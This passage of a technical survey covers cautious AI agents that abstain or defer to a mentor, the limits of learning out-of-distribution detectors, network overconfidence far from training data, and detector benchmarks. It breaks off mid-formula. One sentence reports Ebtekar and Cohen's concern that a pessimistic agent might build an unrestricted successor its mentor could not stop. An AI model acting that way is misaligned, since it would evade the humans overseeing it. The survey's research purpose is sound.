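In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that cannot ask for help. On each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x and either commits, which means following its task policy, or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing gives a reward of r(x), which is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, since one accident can do far more harm than one success does good. The agent observes r(x), with some noise, only when it commits. Regret now compares this agent with one that makes the better choice every round.

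Liaw and Plaut represent everything familiar by a single point, the origin, and measure unfamiliarity by the distance ‖x‖ from it, much as Deep SVDD does with its center. They assume that committing earns a positive reward at the origin and that the reward is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it can't change faster than a fixed rate L:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Suppose the reward at the origin is 0.5 and L is 0.1. The reward at distance d is at least 0.5 − 0.1d, so committing is certainly good within distance 5. At distance 8 the reward could be anything from −0.3 to 1, and at distance 100 anything from −9.5 to 1. Committing may be good at any distance, but the lowest possible reward falls steadily as distance grows.

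A short proof shows why the agent should look at the distance before it commits. Let the reward for committing be 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance, and suppose the agent commits on the first round whatever the input. Its regret on that round is at least L‖x‖ − 1, because it could have abstained for 0. Its expected regret is therefore at least L times the average distance, minus 1. For some distributions, this is infinite. For example, if the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, each of the infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average. Nothing the agent does later can make up for that first commitment. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once all fail in this way.

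This result depends on extreme inputs being common enough. If the average distance is finite, the expected loss from one blind commitment is at most L times that average, which may be large but is finite.

No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if every input is far-OOD. Suppose the input in each of T rounds lies at distance T. In a good world, committing always earns 1. In a bad world, it earns 1 − LT, which is −99 if L is 0.1 and T is 1,000. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in until it commits. If it ever commits, it loses LT − 1 in the bad world. If it never does, it misses a reward of 1 on every round in the good world, or T in total. Both losses grow linearly with T, so the agent's regret is linear in at least one of the two worlds.

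Liaw and Plaut conclude that such an agent should always abstain. In the example, regret alone doesn't support this conclusion. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected loss is 49.5 from testing once and 500 from never testing. Abstaining is better only if the agent must never risk a loss of 99. Their model has no such absolute limit, as they acknowledge, because any fixed loss becomes small compared with a long enough run.

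Between these extremes, an agent can learn when to commit. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the origin with radius ln T, where T is the planned number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. The radius is 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 13.8 for a million, and it doesn't grow as the agent gains experience. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one, even if its inputs are unfamiliar, until it can conclude from the rewards with high confidence that committing there does harm. It then abstains in that cube permanently.

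In the worked example, the worst reward at the edge of the region for a million rounds is about −0.9, a loss the agent can tolerate in order to learn the reward there. The radius grows slowly enough that the worst single loss stays small compared with T, but it keeps growing, so the share of inputs from any fixed distribution that falls outside eventually becomes negligible. The radius does not depend on L. If L were 10 instead of 0.1, a commitment near the edge could lose about 138, and the region would be "trusted" only in the sense that such a loss is small compared with a million rounds.

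The regret inside the region grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)) times a power of ln T. The exponent approaches 1 as the dimension n rises, and an exponent of 1 would mean no guarantee. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimension n | Exponent | Average regret per round after a million rounds | Rounds until the average falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
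| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 10¹⁰² |

An agent that always abstains has an average regret of at most 1, so the last row is hardly better than doing nothing. For ten dimensions and a million rounds, the omitted factor (ln T)^(n+1) exceeds three trillion, which makes the full bound useless. The bound weakens this way because each added dimension multiplies the number of cubes, and the agent must test every cube separately. Liaw and Plaut describe the bound as most meaningful in low dimensions, but a detector built on a neural network's features may work in hundreds of dimensions.

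### Pessimism in place of a detector

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that acts cautiously without a separate detector or any measure of distance. The agent considers an infinite list of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the history and the agent's next action. It assigns each model a probability and updates the probabilities with experience. To choose a plan, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a level β, such as 0.95, and picks the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. It defers to a mentor when that worst-case reward is zero, or when the mentor seems likely to earn sufficiently more than it.

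The example of the coffee robot and the vase shows why this agent avoids causing unprecedented events. The robot's experience fits an ordinary world and a world in which all reward stops forever once a vase breaks equally well. The two models predict the same observations until a vase breaks, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant until then. If β is high enough to include the second model, breaking the vase has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will either do something else or ask.

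Cohen and Hutter turn this argument into a theorem. For an event E that has never happened, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

where w(μ) is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and c_E is the probability of the variant in which E ends all reward, relative to that of the true model. Designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it. They only need an upper limit on how hard it is to compute whether E has happened. The price is a very high β. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, then keeping the chance below 1% takes a β above 0.9999999, and the agent must plan for the worst across nearly every model it can imagine.

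Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero, but they don't prove how long either takes. The agent can be run only with very simple sets of models. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen adds that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human, and that practical approximations might lose the safety guarantee (michaelcohen, 2020). In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah questions whether any method that ignores what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

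In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) found a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could also receive −B, where B is a large number. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan is −1 or below. If B is 100, a 2% chance of receiving −100 forever is enough to make it hand over control, since 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02.

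The agent is suspicious of new events because its initial beliefs cover every environment a computer program could simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. If a short program can recognize an event, then a fairly short program can also describe a world in which that event leads to a reward of −B from then on. The agent can't rule out such a world before the event happens. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never causes an event before a mentor does if B is at least 2^(k+C), where C is a constant and k is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event. The required B therefore doubles with each extra bit.

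Unlike the 2020 result, this one gives a rate, with regret relative to the best mentor growing only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The expected number of times that low value triggers the mentor also stays below a fixed limit. But the agent is still uncomputable, and it avoids beneficial novelties along with harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

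In practice, a learned predictor would have to replace the ideal one. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that both lead to the same decision about calling the mentor if the exact value differs from the threshold by more than (B + 1)b + ζ, where b bounds the predictor's error over whole trajectories and ζ is the planning error. When B is 100, even a b of 0.01 requires a margin of about 1. Raising B to make the agent safer therefore means the predictor must be more accurate. The bound b must hold for every policy the agent considers, including those that lead to situations it has never seen, where learned predictors are least reliable.

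### Where the assumptions give way

The proofs about asking and abstaining require exact distances, but some errors would matter little. If a detector understated every distance by up to a factor of two, the harm from a mistake in the asking algorithm would at most double and the rates would stay the same. The proofs guarantee nothing if the detector places an unfamiliar state right next to a familiar one, as happened with the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect OOD detector, which they call a major open problem, and Plaut leaves open whether standard detectors compute suitable distances.

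The smoothness assumption is harder to defend than it first appears. Plaut and colleagues consider two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would violate local generalization. They answer that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, but such an encoding would already have to reflect where the danger begins, which the agent doesn't know. Similarly, a robot arm that passes a centimeter from a vase is in nearly the same position as one that hits it. A designer can keep the assumption true by choosing a large enough L, but the regret bounds grow with L, so the agent needs a longer deployment before the bounds are informative.

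Some form of the assumption is still needed. Plaut and colleagues show that without it, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to match the mentor on every step. It can't do that even when the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn.

Liaw and Plaut's agent needs a null action that earns a reward of exactly 0 on every input. A fallback with a fixed, known penalty would also work, since only the difference between the two rewards matters. But a fallback whose harm depends on the situation, like landing a drone, would not work, because in a strange enough place the agent would know nothing about either of its options, as in Heaven or Hell. The model also draws each input independently, so abstaining never affects what the agent meets next. In this model, a robot that stopped in front of a vase would face an unrelated situation at the next step.

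A guarantee that relies on a mentor is limited by how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent with zero regret still has a 10% chance of causing one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to deploy the agent if no mentor can avoid catastrophe almost every time. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can approach the best possible reward even if the mentor isn't highly skilled, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Cohen and Hutter require the mentor to avoid causing danger, but not to recognize it in the agent's plans.

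All these models assume that the mentor answers at once, which a human often can't. They also tend to assume that the mentor is equally competent in every situation where the agent asks for help. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor takes over in a situation shaped by what other policies did earlier. For example, a driver who would never have turned onto a flooded road may not know how to get a car off it.

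## Proofs about what a detector can know, and how networks behave far from their data

The guarantees about caution assume a working detector. Designers have to build one from familiar data alone, and learning theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which this is possible. Other researchers have studied how a network's outputs behave far from its training data, which matters because many novelty scores are computed from those outputs.

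### Learning from familiar data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat a detector as a rule that accepts or rejects each input. Leaving aside mistakes in labeling familiar inputs, its error is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, R_in is the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects, and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. Detection is learnable if some method, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the lowest error that any available detector could reach. It has to do so for every pair of distributions under consideration and for every α. Ordinary supervised learning has guarantees that hold for all distributions. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection has none.

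The main obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5, so an input between 0.5 and 1 could be either. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best detector accepts inputs in the overlap as familiar and has a 5% error. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best detector rejects them, again with a 5% error. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they look the same in both cases. A method that chooses wrongly has a 45% error, and more familiar data won't correct it.

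Fang and colleagues express the requirement as a "linear condition", under which, for every α, the lowest possible R must equal (1 − α) times the lowest possible R_in plus α times the lowest possible R_out. In the example, accepting everything brings R_in to 0 and rejecting everything brings R_out to 0, so the condition holds only if the lowest total error is also 0. But no single detector can do both, and the lowest total error is 5%. Overlap arises easily for an agent, for example when the coffee robot's camera points away from the vase and the picture could have come from a kitchen without one.

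Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. Even without overlap, detection using fully connected networks with softmax or energy scores is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels. With a single familiar class, the available detectors must also include almost every way of dividing the inputs into accepted and rejected, which is far more than any practical network can represent.

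A detector can be learned when the possible distributions of data are suitably restricted. In one case, the familiar data come from a finite list of distributions, and for each of them a single detector is nearly the best both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. In another, some available detector makes no errors, and the familiar and unfamiliar inputs together cover a limited space without gaps or sharp concentrations, so any region without familiar data must contain unfamiliar data.

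A third case is far-OOD detection, where every unfamiliar input is at least some minimum distance from the familiar ones. Here the nearest-neighbor method of Sun and colleagues approaches the lowest possible error if the input space is bounded and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with familiar ones, and Fang and colleagues leave open the theoretical question of when such inputs can be detected. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

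### What a designer has to assume

Detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, which seems at odds with such pessimistic theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that part of the difference comes from the definition of learnability. If detection is uniformly learnable, designers can state in advance how many examples will give a certain accuracy, whatever the familiar distribution is. Non-uniform learnability requires only that the method eventually stop and return an accurate detector, and the number of examples this takes depends on the distribution and has no limit known in advance.

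| Assumption about the data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | If the familiar data also fit within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | Yes | If the familiar data also fit within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
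| The same, and familiar inputs have a continuous distribution | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The first row gives a stronger negative result than Fang and colleagues' result. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that accepts everything is wrong 10% of the time, and Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method can guarantee an error below 9%. Their proof uses simple detectors, each of which accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. No method can tell from familiar examples which number to reject. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detectors simple enough for ordinary supervised learning would also be learnable for out-of-distribution detection, as long as one of them was perfect.

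All the positive results use the same cautious rule, which is to accept an input only if no scenario consistent with the data makes it unfamiliar. When the gap is known, the detector accepts every input within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, so all its errors are false alarms, which become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. An agent with too little data would therefore ask for help too often, which is the safer way to fail. But covering a region ten times as wide as the gap takes about ten examples in one dimension and on the order of ten billion in ten dimensions.

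Assuming a gap also means assuming something about the surprising inputs, which the designer of a general-purpose agent can't specify in advance. If the designer assumes too large a gap, the guarantee no longer holds. The gap may also disappear in a network's features, as it did for the dogs that overlapped with cats.

Assuming that the density of familiar inputs is smooth is more useful to such a designer, because the only restriction on unfamiliar inputs is that they can't overlap with familiar ones. If the density changes slowly and is zero wherever an unfamiliar input can occur, then inputs are safe to accept where the density is clearly above zero. The detector estimates the density and accepts only those inputs. Unfamiliar inputs can be arbitrarily close to familiar ones, so this covers some near-OOD cases that previously had little theory. The designer still has to know in advance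 how fast the density can change.

It is reasonable to assume that familiar inputs come from a convex region, one with no dents or holes, but a detector that relies on this assumption can still fail. Such a detector can accept everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the training examples. If nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle, this shape is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the detector rejects almost every new familiar input. A continuous distribution rules out this exact case but allows cases arbitrarily close to it, so the last row has no uniform guarantee.

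For an agent, one kind of learnability can establish that a specific amount of data, such as a year of driving, is enough, while the other establishes only that some amount would be. Both assume that training examples are drawn independently from the distribution the agent will meet, but even a small change in the agent's own behavior can shift that distribution.

### Why confidence can rise with distance

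The softmax baseline depends on networks being less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in ReLU networks, a common type, confidence almost always approaches 100% as the input moves farther in a fixed direction. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

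The proof follows an input x as it is multiplied by a growing number t, which moves it outward along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't enter it again. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one of them forever. From then on, the logit of each class k is

f_k(tx) = t (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the largest slope v_k · x pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to t, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

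Two logits, 2t and t, show how quickly this can happen:

| t | Logits | Softmax probability of the first class | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 0.73 | −2.3 |
| 5 | 10, 5 | 0.993 | −10.0 |
| 10 | 20, 10 | 0.99995 | −20.0 |

The energy score fails here too, because the input has low energy, which is supposed to indicate that it is familiar. The score would work if the logits were −t and −2t, since the energy would rise to about 10 at t = 10.

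The theorem has an exception for classes whose logits grow at the same rate. With logits of 2t and 2t + 1, for example, the probability of the second class stays at 0.73 however large t becomes. Hein and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that no two classes have identical weights v in any region. They consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this assumption.

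To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Most of the resulting images were invalid because their pixel values were too high. But when the researchers cut the values back to the permitted range, both networks' confidence was still above 95% on more than 98% of the images.

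### Remedies and their limits

Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, only moves the problem to larger t. If the constant is 1,000, the first class in the example reaches a probability of 0.99995 at t = 10,000 instead of t = 10. Refusing to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high.

Hein and colleagues instead trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, including noise that an algorithm had altered to raise the network's confidence. For the network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes. On altered noise it fell from 1.00 to 0.11, with no loss of accuracy on familiar photographs. But on photographs from a related dataset with a hundred other classes, it stayed at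 0.76. The training lowered confidence on noise, which a deployed agent will seldom meet, but didn't help with near-OOD images. The theorem also still applies to these networks, which became confident once the inputs were large enough.

Changing the architecture can prevent high confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, so far away all logits approach zero and the classes become equally likely. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) keeps an ordinary network and adds an "unfamiliar" class, whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features, plus a constant. Another class's logit can grow without limit only if the features grow too, and their squares grow faster,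 so the "unfamiliar" logit eventually becomes the largest.

This guarantee holds in the limit as t grows, so it may fail at any particular distance. Suppose the new logit in the example above is 0.01t². At t = 10 it is 1, while the first class's logit is 20, and it overtakes the first class only when t exceeds 200. To detect closer inputs, Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on a separate collection of unfamiliar images, so those detections depend on how well the collection represents the unfamiliar inputs that appear in use.

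Many newer networks contain layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all those values by ten doesn't change the result. Rashid and colleagues point out that this keeps the logits bounded, whereas batch normalization, which rescales by statistics from the training data, does not. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the average output bounded, while some training sets make the output of a standard network grow without limit.

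Ziomek and colleagues also trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on larger proteins than any in training. The predictions explained 50% of the variation with layer normalization and 31% without it. All the networks did about equally well on proteins of familiar size. A bounded output can still be wrong, as Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge, and it can also be incautious. For example, logits as small as 8 and 1 give the first class a probability of 99.9%.

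### Drift toward a constant

Experiments on more natural inputs suggest the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become stranger, a network's outputs tend to approach a constant close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, this prediction is the class frequencies in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a network trained to minimize squared error, it is the average of the training labels.

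Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with changes such as blur, noise, sketches in place of photographs, and patients from another country. To measure how strange each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the outputs generally came to the constant. This held for three training losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers. The evidence is weaker for text than for images, because it comes from one dataset of product reviews, and of the unfamiliar reviews, they kept only those the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice may have produced some of the drift.

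Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals. Each layer multiplies its features by a matrix of weights, and training concentrates these weights on the few directions that familiar features occupy. Unfamiliar features lie partly outside those directions, so less of them gets through. This loss compounds across layers, so a signal that kept 60% of its relative strength at each of five layers would end with about 8%. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced nearly the best constant prediction.

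A classifier with logits of 4 and 0 on a familiar input gives the first class a probability of 98%. If the signal halves, the logits become 2 and 0 and the probability falls to 88%. At a tenth of the original signal, the probability is 60%. The signal instead grows along the rays in the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

Kang and colleagues support part of this mechanism with a proof for simplified ReLU networks. When these networks are deep and wide, training pushes each layer's weights toward a single direction, so features outside that direction produce very small outputs. The final bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the best constant only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set, and this isn't guaranteed.

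Outputs don't always drift toward the constant. Digits that an algorithm had altered to mislead a classifier produced stronger features than normal digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces drifted as expected when the photographs were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when Kang and colleagues added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong signal if it happens to resemble something the network has learned to detect. For example, a robot trained to find mugs might respond strongly to a vase with a handle.

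### Caution built in through the loss

If a network falls back on a constant when it meets something strange, designers can try to make that constant a cautious action. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier that may abstain. It earns +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They train the network to predict the reward of each choice and then take the choice with the highest prediction. With ten equally likely classes, a blind guess earns on average

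0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The best constant prediction is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the default is to abstain. This requires no separate detector or threshold.

The network starts abstaining once its predictions fall below zero, which happens before they reach the constant. For example, a class that is 95% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.75, and a prediction moving from 0.75 toward −3.5 crosses zero about 18% of the way there.

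On four image datasets, this network abstained more often as the images became less like its training data, and it earned higher rewards on them than a standard classifier did. The standard classifier almost never abstained, because the right answer in its training examples was always a class. If its predictions drift on unfamiliar images, they drift toward the most common classes rather than toward abstaining. The two networks earned similar rewards on familiar images, so a test on familiar data would not have revealed the difference. Kang and colleagues don't present their method as the best way to abstain.

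The default depends on the training data as well as the rewards. Suppose one class makes up 90% of the examples. Always guessing it earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, which is better than abstaining, so the same rewards now produce a network that acts on unfamiliar inputs. An agent could easily learn such a default. If driving straight ahead was right in nine out of ten training situations, the agent would drive straight ahead in an unfamiliar one. A larger penalty for errors would restore the cautious default but also make the agent abstain more often in familiar situations. Kang and colleagues tested only single decisions and left tasks with many steps to later work.

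### How both results can hold

The theorem describes what happens when an input grows without limit in one direction. Images can't grow this way because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues say their theorem doesn't apply directly to them. A sketch of a dog differs from training photographs in thousands of dimensions at once, usually without being much larger in magnitude.

Their measurements show both patterns in one network. The standard classifier for animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 0.95 on familiar photographs, between 0.74 and 0.80 on four sets of unfamiliar ones, and 1.00 on the altered noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar photographs, as the drift predicts, and rose on the deliberately constructed inputs. The drift is only a tendency, and it had not gone far here, since 0.74 is still well above the 0.10 that the best constant prediction would give.

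Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also conclude that both results are correct under their own conditions. They limit the claim that outputs diverge to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalization layers, and argue that softmax and normalization keep a classifier's outputs bounded. But the softmax bound doesn't rule out the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which is about softmax probabilities reaching their upper bound of 1. Normalization isn't the whole explanation either, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking in networks without it. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions matters. In very high dimensions, two training inputs are usually almost perpendicular, and the conditions under which they prove that outputs explode seldom hold.

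Newer tests show that the divergence also occurs in networks that don't use ReLU. Rocha and colleagues trained a small network with GELU units, a smooth alternative common in transformers, to compute x² for numbers between −3 and 3. For an input of 200, the network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Its output followed a nearly straight line on both sides of the training range, as did the outputs of 14 of 15 similar networks.

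Rocha and colleagues also tested uncertainty estimates on a ripple-like function, far from the training data. An exact rule recovered from the training data would have determined the answer in 56% of these cases. Ensembles of networks were confidently wrong on those cases, while distance-based scores gave them the highest uncertainty. The researchers consider this a flaw in the distance-based scores, because a system that knew the rule would not need to abstain. For an agent running one of the networks that got the answers wrong, though, the warning would have been correct.

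Rocha and colleagues consider drift in some ways more dangerous than divergence, because a plausible constant looks less suspicious than an absurd number. A controller trained by squared error to choose a steering angle can't abstain and outputs no measure of confidence. If it diverges on a strange road, it may output an angle that the car can't produce, which a simple range check would catch. If it drifts, it outputs the average angle from training, which is probably close to straight ahead and would pass the check even on a bend.

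## Benchmark tests of detectors: near-OOD inputs and new kinds of things

Benchmarks measure how well detectors work on ordinary photographs of things a network has never seen, which the theorem about rising confidence and the experiments on drift don't address. Most of them test image classifiers on one picture at a time, so they can't show whether a detector fires early enough to help an agent.

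### How a benchmark works

Benchmark builders take familiar test images from the classifier's own dataset and unfamiliar ones from datasets whose classes don't overlap with it. They run the detector on both and measure how well its scores separate them. In the ImageNet benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the familiar inputs are 45,000 ImageNet photographs. The near-OOD images are 5,879 photographs from NINCO, a hand-curated set, and 49,000 from SSB-hard, which covers 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. The far-OOD images come from iNaturalist (plants), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs).

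If the "unfamiliar" test set for a classifier trained to recognize dogs contains a few dogs, a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed 1,203 overlapping images from one of their smaller test sets. They also left out two popular sets whose images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. Some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors' settings on the test images themselves, so the benchmark supplies separate unfamiliar images for tuning.

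*ImageNet-OOD* removed a subtler clue, covariate shift, by using images from hand-picked ImageNet-21K classes that differ from familiar images mainly in what they show. On this set, many newer detectors lost their advantage over older ones, because they had been responding more to covariate shift than to new kinds of objects.

### What AUROC hides

Because an agent uses only one threshold, benchmarks also report the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when its threshold produces false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Papers call this number FPR@95, and "miss rate" is a plainer name for it. If familiar and unfamiliar scores both follow bell curves of the same width, the AUROC determines the miss rate at any threshold:

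| AUROC | Missed at 5% false alarms | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% | 42% |

An agent on a long task needs a detector with a low false-alarm rate. At a rate of one in a thousand, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 misses nine out of ten unfamiliar inputs.

Real scores don't follow bell curves, so the AUROC can be even less informative. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that the softmax baseline on one ImageNet classifier had an AUROC of 0.755 on SSB-hard and 0.744 on Textures, but miss rates of 77% and 96%. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would think the two sets were about equally hard.

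### Near and far results for the main scores

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods. These are their AUROCs on ImageNet for scores added to a standard classifier, a ResNet-50:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Largest logit | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mahalanobis distance, minus the distance to a single cloud | 0.770 | 0.864 |
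| Nearest neighbors | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM (features and logits combined) | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH (energy after reshaping the network's activations) | 0.782 | 0.957 |

In the seven years after the softmax baseline, research raised the far-OOD figure by about 0.10 but the near-OOD figure by only 0.02. Training the classifier on artificially varied images and then applying ASH gave the best near-OOD result, 0.822. No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best of these scores on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it did worse than the softmax baseline, and nearest neighbors did best. Zhang and colleagues did not test density models, which had not yet worked at ImageNet's scale.

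The ranking also changes with the classifier. *Don't Replace, Complement* gives these averages for its model:

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD missed | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.783 | 74% | 0.823 | 72% |
| Largest logit | 0.747 | 86% | 0.736 | 90% |
| Energy | 0.648 | 91% | 0.526 | 96% |
| GEN (a variant of entropy) | 0.830 | 59% | 0.900 | 47% |
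| GEN with the paper's added signal | 0.850 | 53% | 0.919 | 37% |

The energy score was much better than the softmax baseline at detecting far-OOD inputs on the ResNet-50, but on this model it is close to guessing. Adding the signal from a subspace of the features improved every score, but the best combination still misses about half of the near-OOD images.

### Detectors built on large pretrained models

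Defenders of OOD detection reply that these classifiers learned from too little data. A network trained on a billion varied images should have features for many things outside its thousand classes. Good evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels, with a linear classifier on top, and it beat an ordinary classifier of the same design in every detection test. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a Mahalanobis score to the unchanged features of the newer DINOv3. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.990 over nine pairs of image datasets, with a low of 0.923.

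In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on the standard ImageNet sets with EVA02-L, a large pretrained classifier. The AUROC of the best detector for each set averaged 0.947 on the two near-OOD sets and 0.976 on the three far-OOD sets. That gap of 0.03 compares with 0.14 for the best near-OOD method in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The miss rates differ more, at 25% for near-OOD and 9% for far-OOD.

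These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. A developer who doesn't know what the agent will meet can't choose the best of 21 detectors for it. EVA02-L also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard, so it had already seen the "unfamiliar" classes. Li and colleagues noticed the same problem when they compared 54 models. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, although their accuracy on familiar images barely changed. Wide pretraining still helps an agent that later meets those objects, but these results don't show how well the detector would handle objects that were also missing from pretraining.

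Rozumnyi and colleagues built a harder test from mislabeled ImageNet images. From 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabeling project could not assign to any of the thousand classes, annotators kept the 655 in which they could identify an object from outside those classes. One showed a small fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet had labeled an electric ray. The best detector for EVA02-L missed 65% of these images. The lowest miss rate for any ordinary classifier was 64.4%, with a version of DINOv3 that has 6.7 billion parameters. For a ResNet-50, the best detector missed 80.2%. This is an extreme sample, because ImageNet's original labelers had mislabeled every image, and a robot that mistakes one fish for another may do no harm. But the results show that near-OOD detection is still a problem when the distinctions are finer.

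Vision-language models offer another approach, since they can compare an image with any written label. Some detectors use a list of "negative" labels for things outside the familiar classes. For each label t, they compute a(x, t), the exponential of the similarity between the image and the label divided by 0.01. The novelty score is the share of the total that falls on negative labels:
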